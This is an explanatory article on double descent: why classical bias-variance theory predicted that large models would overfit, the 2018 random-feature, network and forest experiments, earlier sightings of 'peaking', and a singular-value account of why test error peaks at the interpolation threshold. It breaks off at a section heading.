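# Double descent and the failure of classical learning theory to anticipate deep learning

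## What learning theory led people to expect of large models

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's errors change as the model grows. On new data, the error first falls with size, then rises to a peak at roughly the size where the model can just reproduce its training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). The second fall was surprising because statistics courses had long taught that a model big enough to reproduce its training data exactly would predict badly, and that enlarging it further would make its predictions worse. The older account works well for many methods, and universities still teach it.

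### Fitting old data and predicting new data

Supervised learning starts from examples, each an input paired with its right answer, such as an image of a handwritten digit with the digit it shows, or a flat's floor area with its price. The aim is a rule that answers well for new inputs. Someone picks a family of candidate rules with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure searches for the parameter values that bring the rule's answers closest to the given ones. The rule's average mistake on these examples is the training error, and its average mistake on new examples from the same source is the test error. People care about the test error, but the new examples aren't available during training, so the procedure minimizes the training error instead. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the classical question as how large a sample must be before the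 rule with the lowest training error does about as well on new data as the best rule in the family.

A model's error on the data it was fitted to is sometimes a good estimate of its error on new data. In an example from University of Washington course slides, a cubic curve fitted to 32 points has a mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between prediction and answer) of 174 on those points and 192 on 30 new ones.

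A polynomial of degree $k$, $w_0 + w_1x + \dots + w_kx^k$, has $k+1$ parameters, so raising the degree makes the model larger. Degree $n-1$ is always enough to pass through $n$ points with different values of $x$. Fitting the training data exactly, with zero training error, is called interpolation, and the smallest model size that allows it is the interpolation threshold.

Suppose we measure a quantity at $x = 0, 1, \dots, 10$, and its true value is zero everywhere. Ten readings are right, but the middle one, at $x = 5$, comes out as 1. The best-fitting constant is 1/11, which is wrong by about 0.09 everywhere, and the best-fitting straight line is the same flat line. The degree-ten polynomial goes through all eleven points, so its training error is zero. Yet halfway between the first two measurements, both of which are correct, its value is about 4.9, because the curve has to swing widely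 near the ends to fit the one wrong reading in the middle.

This is overfitting, in which the model fits chance features of the training data and its test error rises as a result. Underfitting is the opposite failure, which the flat-line example doesn't show because the true function is so simple. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, uses noisy points from a sine wave instead. A straight line fits both the training points and new points poorly, a very flexible curve fits every training point but predicts new ones poorly, and a moderately flexible curve predicts new points best. The test error forms a U when plotted against the degree of the polynomial. In the example in Gardos's (2026) slides for a Boston University data science course, the bottom of the U is at degree three.

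### The bias-variance decomposition

The standard explanation of the U-shaped curve comes from a short piece of algebra. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) brought it to neural network researchers, but the idea is older. Neal traces it to 1952, when the statistician Ulf Grenander wrote of an "uncertainty principle".

Imagine collecting the training data over and over. Each training set $D$ yields a slightly different fitted rule, and so a different prediction $f(x;D)$ at some fixed input $x$. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the average of those predictions over all possible training sets, and $g(x)$ for the true average answer at $x$. For a new answer $y$ at that input, the expected squared error is

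$$E\big[(y - f(x;D))^2\big] = E\big[(y-g(x))^2\big] + \big(\bar f(x)-g(x)\big)^2 + E\big[(f(x;D)-\bar f(x))^2\big].$$

The proof splits the gap between answer and prediction into three pieces, $y-g$, $g-\bar f$ and $\bar f-f$, and squares their sum. The cross terms average to zero because the first and last pieces each have mean zero and the noise in a new answer is independent of the training set.

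The first term on the right is noise in the answers themselves, which no prediction rule can remove. The second is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the method's predictions over many possible training sets. The third is the variance, which measures how much the predictions change from one training set to another. If the mistakes in the eleven measurements are random and average out to zero, the degree-ten polynomial has no bias, because averaging enough of those wild curves recovers the flat line. Its error beyond the noise is all variance. At the other extreme, as Geman and colleagues point out, a person could choose a function in advance and ignore the data. This eliminates the variance but leaves whatever bias that function has.

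The bias-variance decomposition does not depend on the size of the model. It holds for a constant, a degree-ten polynomial and a network with a billion parameters. To get a U-shaped error curve from it, we also have to assume that bias falls as the model grows, which is usually reasonable, and that variance keeps rising, at some point faster than bias falls. The second assumption is about how particular methods behave, and it could be false for some of them. Neal points out that less bias would have to mean more variance if the total error were constant, but the total can change, so bias and variance can both fall.

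Still, people had decent reasons to believe that variance rises as a model becomes more flexible. Nearest-neighbour prediction averages the answers at the $k$ training points closest to a new point. A smaller $k$ makes the rule more flexible, and the variance due to noisy answers is proportional to $1/k$. Geman and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with two classes on either side of a sine curve, fitting the rule to 100 independently drawn training sets of 100 points each. Bias rose and variance fell as they added neighbours. The best choice was two or three neighbours with clean labels, and eight or nine when they blurred the boundary between the classes, which made averaging more useful.

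In ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear model, the variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is $\sigma^2 p/n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This variance grows linearly with $p$. But the formula assumes that the data determine a single best setting of the parameters, which they cannot do once $p$ exceeds $n$. The clearest theoretical result supporting the rising arm of the U therefore applies only up to the interpolation threshold, and extending the arm beyond it was extrapolation.

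Learning theorists also drew support from generalization bounds, which are theorems that give an upper limit on test error. This limit is usually the training error plus a term that grows with some measure of the model's capacity, such as the VC dimension. Capacity means how wide a range of functions the model can represent, and for many models these measures grow roughly with the number of parameters. However, test error can fall even as its upper limit rises. As Neal notes, showing that large models must do badly would require a lower bound on test error for the cases that come up in practice.

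### The warnings and the advice

Textbooks mostly taught the tradeoff without this qualification. The best-known warning, in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, is that a model with zero training error is overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly". Belkin and colleagues quoted it in 2018 and described the view as still widely accepted. Another textbook, by James and colleagues, states as a general rule that with more flexible methods "the variance will increase and the bias will decrease". *Modeling Basics*, Tibshirani and Wasserman's 2015 notes for a course at Carnegie Mellon, covered the tradeoff under the heading "You (should) already know this stuff". Hastie and his co-authors did write "typically", and their warning is sound for polynomials fitted by least squares, but people applied it too broadly.

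Geman and colleagues argued that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". A machine versatile enough to approximate a broad range of functions must be sensitive to the peculiarities of its training data, and so needs a very large training set. They concluded that the feedforward networks of their day were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning", and that faster or more parallel hardware would not help. They thought that learning a complex task was essentially impossible unless the designer built suitable biases into the machine beforehand. Their measurements on networks supported the rule less clearly than those on nearest neighbours, and Neal later re-examined the network results.

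*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) summarizes the conventional wisdom that a neural network with too few parameters cannot fit even its training data and one with too many overfits, so one should look for a size in between. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and its parameters are mostly the weights on the connections between them. The units between input and output are called hidden units. To find the right size, one sets aside some examples, fits models of several sizes to the rest, and keeps the size with the lowest error on the held-out examples. For decision trees, which predict by a sequence of branching questions, the custom was to grow a large tree and prune it back.

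Another way is to keep the model's size fixed and restrain the fitting. Regularization is anything that pushes training towards simpler solutions. One form, weight decay, penalizes large weights. Krogh and Hertz used a linear network in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* to explain why this can reduce test error. Another form is early stopping. Geman and colleagues trained a network with only four hidden units on 200 handwritten digits, after flipping a fifth of the pixels at random to make the task harder. The error on digits outside the training set was lowest after about 100 rounds of training. After that, the network kept fitting its training data better but predicted new digits less well, because variance rose while bias continued to fall. In the classical picture, all these methods accept a little bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance.

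### Networks that kept improving

By the mid-2010s, people training neural networks were ignoring much of this advice, and their results did not suffer. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with a single hidden layer, making the layer steadily wider. They used two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They added no explicit regularization and trained the networks to convergence.

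A small network with 32 hidden units and 3,520 weights was enough to reach zero training error on MNIST, using 50,000 training images shrunk to 100 pixels each. On the U-shaped account, adding more units should then raise the test error, since the fit to the training data cannot improve and the variance should grow. Instead, the test error kept falling as the layer widened, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images.

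Recognizing digits might require a wide network, in which case the extra units would still have been reducing bias. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues relabelled all the data to match the outputs of a small trained network, with four hidden units for MNIST and sixteen for CIFAR-10, so that any network at least that wide could represent the labels perfectly. Test error still fell as width increased beyond the point of exact fit. They then tried to provoke overfitting by adding label noise, randomly changing 5 percent of the training labels. They saw no significant overfitting, and wider networks still did better. Weight decay improved the results slightly, but width still helped.

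This paper tested small networks on shrunken images with only five percent noise, but other groups repeatedly found the same thing. Neal lists eight papers from 2015 to 2019, including this one, in which wider networks predicted better than narrower ones. According to Belkin and colleagues, it had become best practice to choose a network large enough to reach zero training error easily. Such a network is overparameterized, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than an exact fit requires. Teaching has changed more slowly, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) still introduces the U-shaped curve as the classical paradigm, though it also describes the second fall in error beyond the interpolation threshold.

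In 1992, Geman and colleagues noted that when a polynomial's degree exceeds the number of data points, many different curves fit the data perfectly, and which one is found may depend critically on the algorithm and its starting point. They counted this as a source of variance. The large networks of the 2010s also had an enormous number of exact fits available, and Neyshabur and colleagues believed that the vast majority of those would "horribly overfit". Yet training kept finding fits that predicted well, and their predictions improved as the networks grew. This raises the questions of why training finds such fits and how test error changes as a model grows past the size recommended in textbooks.

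## The second fall in test error: the 2018 experiments and earlier sightings

To find out what happens to test error beyond the size that textbooks recommend, researchers need a model that can grow in small steps through the interpolation threshold and a training procedure that finds the best fit at every size. Neural networks can grow this way, but training them often doesn't find the best fit. In a paper posted in December 2018, Belkin and colleagues started with random Fourier features, a simpler model that meets both requirements, before turning to neural networks and decision trees.

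### Random features on handwritten digits

The model computes $N$ features of an input $x$ and adds them up with adjustable coefficients:

$$h(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, e^{i\langle v_k, x\rangle}.$$

Here $x$ is an image written as a list of pixel values. The expression $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ multiplies each pixel value by the matching entry of a vector $v_k$ and adds up the products, and the exponential turns that sum into a wave. The vectors $v_k$ are chosen at random before training, and training adjusts only the coefficients $a_k$. This amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays fixed at random values.

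Because $h$ is linear in its coefficients, fitting it is a least-squares problem that can be solved exactly, and the result does not depend on where training starts. Once $N$ exceeds the number of training examples $n$, many choices of coefficients fit the data exactly. From these, Belkin and colleagues chose the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum.

They trained the model on 10,000 MNIST images. It had ten outputs, one per digit, and the target for each image was 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Each output had its own $N$ coefficients to match 10,000 targets, so an exact fit first became possible at $N = 10{,}000$.

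With few features, the test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It then climbed to a peak at exactly 10,000 features, the smallest number that let the model fit the training data. Belkin and colleagues report that this model had no predictive ability as a classifier; guessing among ten digits is wrong about 90% of the time. With more features, the error dropped steeply and ended up below the lowest point of the U.

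Test error did not rise again as $N$ grew further. As $N$ grows without limit, the model approaches a kernel machine, a method that predicts from how similar a new input is to each training example. The kernel machine did better on these digits than the model with any finite number of features. The size of the fitted coefficients also peaked at the threshold and shrank beyond it, and Belkin and colleagues attributed the second fall in test error to this shrinkage. In a small illustration with ten data points and a related kind of feature, the scaled norm of the coefficients was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 features looked much smoother.

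They repeated the experiment on small photographs (CIFAR-10, turned to greyscale), photographed digits (SVHN), recorded speech (TIMIT) and newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups). Each time they used 10,000 examples, and the threshold and the peak came at 10,000 features. They ran each of these experiments only once because the results hardly varied between runs. Replacing the waves with the piecewise-linear units common in modern networks gave very similar curves on MNIST and SVHN. On SVHN they had to add a penalty of $4 \cdot 10^{-6}$ on the coefficients to keep the computation numerically stable near the threshold.

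Belkin and colleagues used an artificial problem to show that the peak does not require wrong labels. The task was to learn a function on a circle from 256 measurements. The true function was a sum of waves of many frequencies, with higher frequencies contributing less. A model of size $N$ could use $N$ frequencies picked at random, with low ones more likely. Averaged over 20 trials, the error peaked at $N = 256$ both when the measurements were perfect and when they contained some noise. In both cases the largest models did better than the best model below the threshold. Other sample sizes, from 64 to 2,048, gave similar results.

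### Networks with one hidden layer

In an ordinary network, training also adjusts the first layer, and there is no formula for the best fit. Training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each reducing the error on a few training examples. For small networks, the result depends heavily on the random starting weights. A larger network can get stuck and finish with a higher training error than a smaller one, and this variation can hide the shape of the curve.

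Belkin and colleagues dealt with the problem by reusing weights. They trained a small network, copied its weights into the next larger one, gave the additional hidden units small random weights, and trained again. This made the training error fall steadily with size. Above the threshold, where networks reach nearly zero training error without reused weights, they started each one from random weights.

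The training set was 4,000 MNIST digits of 784 pixels each. In a network with $H$ hidden units, each hidden unit has 784 weights and an offset, and each of the ten outputs has $H$ weights and an offset. The number of parameters is therefore

$$785H + 10(H+1) = 795H + 10.$$

An exact fit has to match 40,000 numbers, ten for each of 4,000 images, and Belkin and colleagues observed the threshold at about 40,000 parameters. A network with $H$ hidden units has $795H + 10$ parameters, and setting this equal to 40,000 gives $H \approx 50.3$. The peak is therefore at about 50 hidden units, and anyone who started with a few hundred would already be well past it on this dataset. The curve had the same general shape as the one for random features, with test error falling again beyond the peak.

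This threshold seems to conflict with the earlier result of Neyshabur and colleagues, whose network of only 3,520 weights reached zero training error on 50,000 images of digits. At ten parameters per image, that should have taken 500,000 parameters. The likely reason is that the two groups used different measures of error. A network classifies an image correctly if the right output is the largest of the ten, but a squared error of zero requires all ten outputs to equal their targets. The interpolation threshold therefore depends on the measure of error as well as on the data and the model.

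Reusing weights is a weakness in the design. Below the threshold, each network inherited weights from a smaller one, and its training could stop as soon as it classified every training digit correctly. Above the threshold, each network started afresh and always trained for the full 6,000 passes through the data. Because the procedure changes just where the peak appears, the change itself might be producing the peak. Belkin and colleagues checked this on MNIST by starting every network from random weights. The results varied much more and the training error no longer fell steadily, but they could still clearly see the double descent. They also found it on a reduced version of CIFAR-10, with only cats and dogs and images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, but for that dataset they reported only the version with reused weights. All the network curves are averages over five runs.

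Belkin and colleagues thought that some large networks fall short of the peak. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about a million examples in about a thousand classes, so by the same count an exact fit could take a billion parameters. Many networks trained on ImageNet at the time were smaller than that, and Belkin and colleagues considered the classical U-shaped curve the better guide for them.

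### Forests and boosting

The third kind of model was the decision tree, which repeatedly splits inputs into groups according to their features. The final groups are called leaves, and every input in a leaf gets the same prediction. More leaves make a tree more flexible. A tree with as many leaves as there are training examples can always fit them exactly, so it gains nothing from growing further. To extend the curve, Belkin and colleagues averaged the predictions of several fully grown trees, as in a random forest. The trees differ because each split is chosen using only a random selection of the input features, whose size is the square root of the total number (28 of 784 pixels for MNIST).

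The horizontal axis of their forest curve therefore shows the number of leaves in one tree up to the threshold, and the number of trees beyond it. For 10,000 MNIST digits, the test error shows a double descent, falling the second time as more trees are averaged. Critics later objected that this second fall begins exactly where the axis switches from leaves to trees.

Random forests normally train each tree on a random resample of the data, which prevents a single tree from fitting all the examples. Belkin and colleagues turned off resampling for their main forest experiment, but they got similar curves in further tests with it on. In those further tests, the initial U-shaped part of the curve was harder to see when they counted misclassified examples instead of measuring squared error.

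They got another such curve from boosting, which adds small trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. They added trees with at most ten leaves each until the model fit the training data exactly, then averaged several such models. The peak was clear when each new tree contributed at 85 percent of full strength. When they reduced this to 10 percent, a common way to make boosting fit more gradually, the double descent was less apparent.

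### Why the curve had gone unnoticed

People had been fitting models of different sizes for decades without drawing this curve. Belkin and colleagues suggested several reasons, most of which are habits that keep a model away from the threshold or flatten the peak.

Classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features, so they did not vary the size of the model over a wide range. When they used richer families of functions, they almost always smoothed or regularized the fit. Regularization can prevent an exact fit, and even a little can shrink the peak in test error. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) note in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features* that Leo Breiman and David Freedman had studied one of the same linear models with random features decades earlier, but only up to the point where the number of features equals the number of examples, and the second fall begins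 just beyond that point.

Random Fourier features could have revealed the whole curve, but people used them to approximate kernel machines with less computation, as their inventors had proposed. They save computation only when there are far fewer features than examples. Based on theoretical analyses, some researchers recommended a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{n}\log n$ for $n$ examples. For 10,000 examples that is around 900 if the constant is close to one, less than a tenth of the way to the threshold. Kernel machines, which correspond to infinitely many features, were already familiar and worked well. So researchers knew both ends of the curve and had little practical reason to look at the middle.

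The peak was harder to see in neural networks for several other reasons. Random starting weights make results vary, which blurs the left side of the curve. Practitioners usually stop training early, which, like other regularization, can hide the peak. The peak is also narrow, so someone who tries only a few network sizes can miss it and conclude that larger networks are simply better. Neal likewise wrote that seeing it can require closely spaced model sizes and particular experimental settings. The peak's narrowness might explain the smooth curves of Neyshabur and colleagues. Their main comparison used neither weight decay nor early stopping, so these cannot have removed a peak there.

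### The peak before 2018

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues published the journal version, *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2019. They called the curve a "previously unknown pattern" in a summary on the first page, but acknowledged later in the paper that others had already seen the transition in neural networks. They cited a 1997 paper by Siegfried Bös and Manfred Opper and three from 2017 and 2018, one of which compares the threshold to jamming, the point at which particles become so densely packed that they lock into place.

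Many readers thought the pattern was new. In December 2019, the forum post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* credited Belkin and colleagues with discovering it. The following spring, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) objected that the phenomenon had not been overlooked. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to the journal that had published Belkin and colleagues' paper, they pointed to work going back to 1989.

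The older work concerns a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of an input's features and chooses a class by the sum's sign. Its weights are found by coding the two classes as numbers and fitting them by least squares, using the minimum-norm solution when there are more features than examples. The physicists who studied it called this the pseudo-inverse solution, after the matrix operation that computes it. Belkin and colleagues fitted their random features the same way, so their first experiment closely resembles the older ones, except that it uses waves as features instead of the raw inputs.

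According to Loog and colleagues, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier demonstrated double descent in 1989 in experiments on artificial data. They kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of training examples. A plot of error against sample size, called a learning curve, can show the same peak because the peak depends roughly on the ratio $\alpha = n/N$ of examples to features. Adding features to a fixed dataset or adding data to a fixed model can bring this ratio to 1. Opper and colleagues derived the peak mathematically in 1990. They let the number of features go to infinity while holding the ratio fixed, and proved for particular settings that the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as $\alpha$ moves away from 1 in either direction.

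Robert Duin's *Classifiers in almost empty spaces* (2000) contains the first curves on real data that resemble those of 2018. The paper is about building reliable classifiers from very few examples. Duin, who worked on pattern recognition at Delft, varied the number of features, as Belkin and colleagues later did. Loog and colleagues invited readers to compare two of his plots with the 2018 curve for random features on MNIST.

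Duin's group had known about the peak for some time. He and Marina Skurichina described it in *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* and called it "peaking". As the training set grows, the error of the pseudo-inverse classifier falls to a minimum, rises to a maximum where the number of examples equals the number of features, and then falls again, so collecting more data can make the classifier worse. Their remedy, which now looks like a deliberate use of the second fall, was to add purely random features when the number of features equalled the number of examples. These features carried no information about the classes, but they improved the classifier by moving it past its threshold.

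Other researchers looked for ways to reduce the peak. Vallet and colleagues had already shown in 1989 that regularization helps. In 2016 Krijthe and Loog found that adding unlabeled examples could act as a regularizer but could also make the peak worse. Some methods have no peak. In Duin's experiments, the error of the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary with the widest possible gap, changed steadily in one direction. Opper and colleagues had derived the same result for a closely related method. Having as many parameters as examples is therefore not enough to produce a peak, which also depends on how the method chooses its fit.

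The name "peaking" probably hindered the spread of the finding, because it already had another meaning. In pattern recognition, the peaking phenomenon usually meant that a classifier's accuracy reaches a maximum and then declines as features are added, which is the U-shaped error curve turned upside down. Both meanings appear in *Trunk's example*, a post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps. The post presents an artificial problem in which each new feature is less informative than the last, and its main point is that every classifier eventually gets worse. One of them, the Fisher discriminant, also has a "very remarkable peak" in its error at exactly 50 features, where there are as many features as examples. The post defers discussion of this peak and refers readers to a paper by Skurichina in the meantime.

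So even people who knew the peak well could keep teaching the classical rule. In *Curse of dimensionality*, another post on 37steps, the writer recalls telling hundreds of students over 25 years to avoid having many features relative to the number of examples, and nobody complained. The writer eventually decided that the mathematics was right but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong, because neural networks and support vector machines kept giving good results when, according to the rule, they should not have.

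### What was new in 2018

Loog and colleagues acknowledged that the 2018 paper's findings go "significantly" beyond those for minimum-norm linear regression, and gave the two-layer networks and the random forests as examples. Belkin and colleagues answered in the same issue, in May 2020, with the one-page *Reply to Loog et al.: Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon*. The title suggests that they saw their contribution in something other than the peak. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, a later paper by other researchers, similarly credits the physicists of around 1990 with first observing double descent, and more recent research with seeing what it meant for modern machine learning.

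The peak in minimum-norm linear classifiers was already known from experiments on artificial and real data and from a mathematical derivation for idealized cases. Belkin and colleagues mainly added breadth. They found the same shape on images, speech and text, in models that had seemed to have little in common, and they connected it to the puzzle of why large networks predict well. The forest curve is the least convincing evidence because of its axis. The random-feature curves are the cleanest but also the closest to earlier results. The two-layer networks therefore matter most for the claim that the pattern is general, but those experiments were small.

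The other addition was the finding that the largest models usually beat the best small one. This matters more in practice than the peak. If the error fell from its peak but levelled off above the bottom of the U, the textbook advice to look for a size in between would still be right. Learning curves like those of 1989 are badly suited to testing whether the largest models do better, because they vary the amount of data and keep the model's size fixed. The model is overparameterized only where data are scarcest, so a high error there may just reflect the lack of data. To find out, one has to hold the data fixed and vary the model. Duin did this in 2000, but Loog and colleagues cited his curves for their shape and did not claim that his largest models beat his best small ones.

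It is less certain how widely this second finding holds. Belkin and colleagues wrote only that it "usually" held in their experiments, and noise in the labels can reverse it. Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe tested this in the published version of *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2020). Belkin and colleagues had cited the 2017 version among the earlier sightings. Advani and Saxe trained networks of different widths for a long time on answers generated by a fixed rule plus noise. Double descent generally appeared, but the overparameterized networks predicted best only when the noise was low, and smaller networks did better when it was high. In the two linear models that Belkin, Hsu and Xu analysed mathematically, the error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples, but only sometimes falls to its lowest value beyond that point.

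## Why error peaks when a model can only just fit its data

The degree-ten polynomial that swung widely through eleven measurements had eleven coefficients, one per point, so it was exactly at its interpolation threshold. Linear regression shows why error is so high at this threshold, because its solution has a formula and its expected error can be calculated exactly. The same explanation covers polynomials and random Fourier features, because they are linear in their coefficients.

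### The regression model

Each of $n$ training examples consists of $p$ numbers, its features, and an answer. Write the features as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and the answers as a vector $y$. Suppose that

$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ contains $p$ unknown coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Fitting produces estimated coefficients $\hat\beta$, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is $x\cdot\hat\beta$.

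With fewer features than examples, usually no coefficients fit every answer, and least squares picks those with the smallest sum of squared errors. With more features than examples, infinitely many choices fit exactly, and we take the minimum-norm solution, as with the random Fourier features. As long as no feature (below the threshold) or example (above it) is an exact combination of the others, the formulas are

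$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y \quad (p<n), \qquad \hat\beta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y \quad (p>n).$$

At $p=n$ the matrix is square and both formulas reduce to $X^{-1}y$. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, stress that few exact fits exist near this point. At the threshold there is only one, so the procedure must return it, however erratic it is.

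Ordinary training also finds the exact fit with the smallest coefficients, so choosing that fit is not arbitrary. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent reaches this minimum-norm solution if it starts with all coefficients at zero and takes small enough steps. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the result is also a weighted sum of the training inputs. The minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit with that form.

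### How an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 2

Suppose the right answer is the sum of two features, so their true coefficients are both 1. The two training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), with right answers 2 and 2.1, but someone records the second answer as 2.2. The only coefficients that fit both recorded answers are 0 and 2. For the new input (1, −1), these coefficients predict −2 instead of 0, an error twenty times the recording mistake of 0.1.

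The two inputs differ only by 0.1 in the second feature, but their answers differ by 0.2. To fit both exactly, the model has to double the second coefficient and reduce the first to zero to compensate. The resulting error is small near the training inputs. At (1, 1.05), the model predicts 2.1 instead of the correct 2.05.

Adding a third example, the input (1, −1) with its correct answer of 0, helps a great deal. Least squares then gives coefficients of about 1.02 and 1.03. The model no longer fits every answer, and most of the recording error becomes training error.

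Adding a feature instead works nearly as well. If the two earlier examples gain a third feature that has no bearing on the answer, equal to 1 for the first and −1 for the second, many sets of coefficients fit exactly. The minimum-norm solution is about 1.00, 1.05 and −0.05, and it still reproduces the wrong answer of 2.2. But the examples differ by 2 in the new feature, so a tiny coefficient on it accounts for about half of the gap between the answers. When the first two features are (1, −1), the prediction is now within 0.1 of the truth for any value of the third feature between −1 and 1. This is a very small version of Skurichina and Duin's remedy of adding random features.

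### Directions in which the examples barely vary

The general version of this argument uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$X = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top.$$

The vectors $v_r$ are directions in the space of features, all at right angles to each other. The singular value $\sigma_r$ measures how much the training examples vary along $v_r$: its square is the sum of the squares of their components in that direction. The entries of $u_r$ give each example's component, scaled so that $u_r$ has length 1. (The singular values $\sigma_r$ have a subscript, unlike the noise variance $\sigma^2$.)

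In the example with two inputs, the singular values are 2.05 and 0.049. The smaller value corresponds roughly to the direction in which one feature rises as the other falls, and the new input (1, −1) lies almost entirely along that direction. Adding either the third example or the third feature raises the smaller singular value to 1.41.

To recover the coefficients, fitting has to undo the multiplication by $X$, and this means dividing by the singular values. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, use this to write the prediction error for a new input below the threshold as

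$$x\cdot\hat\beta - x\cdot\beta = \sum_r \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,(x\cdot v_r)\,(u_r\cdot\varepsilon).$$

The middle factor is how far the new input extends in direction $r$. The last factor is the amount of noise in the answers that lines up with that direction. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ amplifies this noise about 20 times in the example's weak direction. Above the threshold, the same sum appears plus a bias term.

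For a training input, the middle factor is proportional to $\sigma_r$, which cancels the division by $\sigma_r$. The textbook variance formula $\sigma^2p/n$ therefore shows no peak. It averages over the training inputs, where weak directions don't inflate the error, and it rises steadily to only $\sigma^2$ at the threshold.

To explain why weak directions appear near $p=n$, Schaeffer and colleagues consider adding examples one at a time. The first example adds variation in one direction. The second probably overlaps partly with the first, so only the remainder adds variation in a new direction. After $p-1$ examples, one direction remains uncovered, and the next example is unlikely to extend far along it. Further examples add variation in all directions, including the weak one.

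The same happens when the data stay fixed and the model grows. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that, for any data and any added features, the smallest singular value never rises until there are as many features as examples, and never falls after that. For independent Gaussian features, it is roughly the gap between $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt p$. With 100 examples, it is about 2.9 at 50 features, 0.5 at both 90 and 110, and 4.1 at 200.

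### How high the peak is

For independent Gaussian features with mean zero and variance one, Belkin and colleagues calculated the expected error exactly in their paper on two linear models. The part due to noise in the training answers, which is the variance, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \quad (p\le n-2), \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \quad (p\ge n+2),$$

and it is infinite when $p$ is $n-1$, $n$ or $n+1$. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the values are:

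| Features | Calculation | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50/49 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 90/9 | 10 |
| 98 | 98/1 | 98 |
| 99 to 101 | – | infinite |
| 102 | 100/1 | 100 |
| 110 | 100/9 | 11 |
| 200 | 100/99 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 100/899 | 0.1 |

Measured test error also includes the noise in the new answers, which adds 1 throughout, and above the threshold it includes bias.

The formulas have a fairly simple geometric derivation. For these features the variance is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the $1/\sigma_r^2$. Above the threshold, this sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $(XX^\top)^{-1}$, one for each example. Each entry is 1 divided by the squared length of the part of that example that no linear combination of the others can reproduce. The other $n-1$ examples take up $n-1$ of the $p$ dimensions, which leaves $p-n+1$ for this part. Its squared length is therefore a sum of $p-n+1$ squared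 Gaussian numbers, and the average of its reciprocal is $1/(p-n-1)$. The $n$ entries then sum to $n/(p-n-1)$ on average. The same argument works below the threshold with features and examples swapped.

When only one or two dimensions are left over, the remainder is close to zero often enough to make the average of its reciprocal infinite. Any single training set still gives a finite error, because a random square matrix is almost never exactly singular. But a few training sets give matrices so close to singular that their errors dominate the average. An experiment therefore always shows a finite peak, whose height depends partly on which training sets happen to be drawn.

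With 1,000 features the variance is about the same as with ten, although the larger model reproduces every noisy answer and the smaller one can't. So fitting noise exactly does not by itself make predictions bad. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) makes a similar point about classifiers. All classifiers that fit their training labels exactly store the same amount of label noise, but they differ in how much their predictions for new inputs depend on the particular training set. Nikolaou describes double descent as a peak in this dependence.

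The Gaussian assumption is needed mainly for exact values. When $n$ and $p$ are both large and $\gamma = p/n$, Hastie and colleagues give the variance as $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ below the threshold and $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$ above it, for independent features from a wide range of distributions. Below the threshold, the limit is the same even for correlated features, under mild conditions. These limits are close to the exact values except right beside the peak. For 98 features and 100 examples, the limiting formula gives $49\sigma^2$, while the exact value is $98\sigma^2$.

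Counting features can give the wrong location for the peak, because a feature that merely combines earlier ones adds no new direction. When a linear regression experiment in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) included one such redundant feature for every original one, the peak moved from $n$ features to $2n$. Error can also peak more than once if the smallest singular values approach zero at more than one size. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) reports a single peak for ordinary data and additional peaks after data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples.

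### Three conditions for a peak

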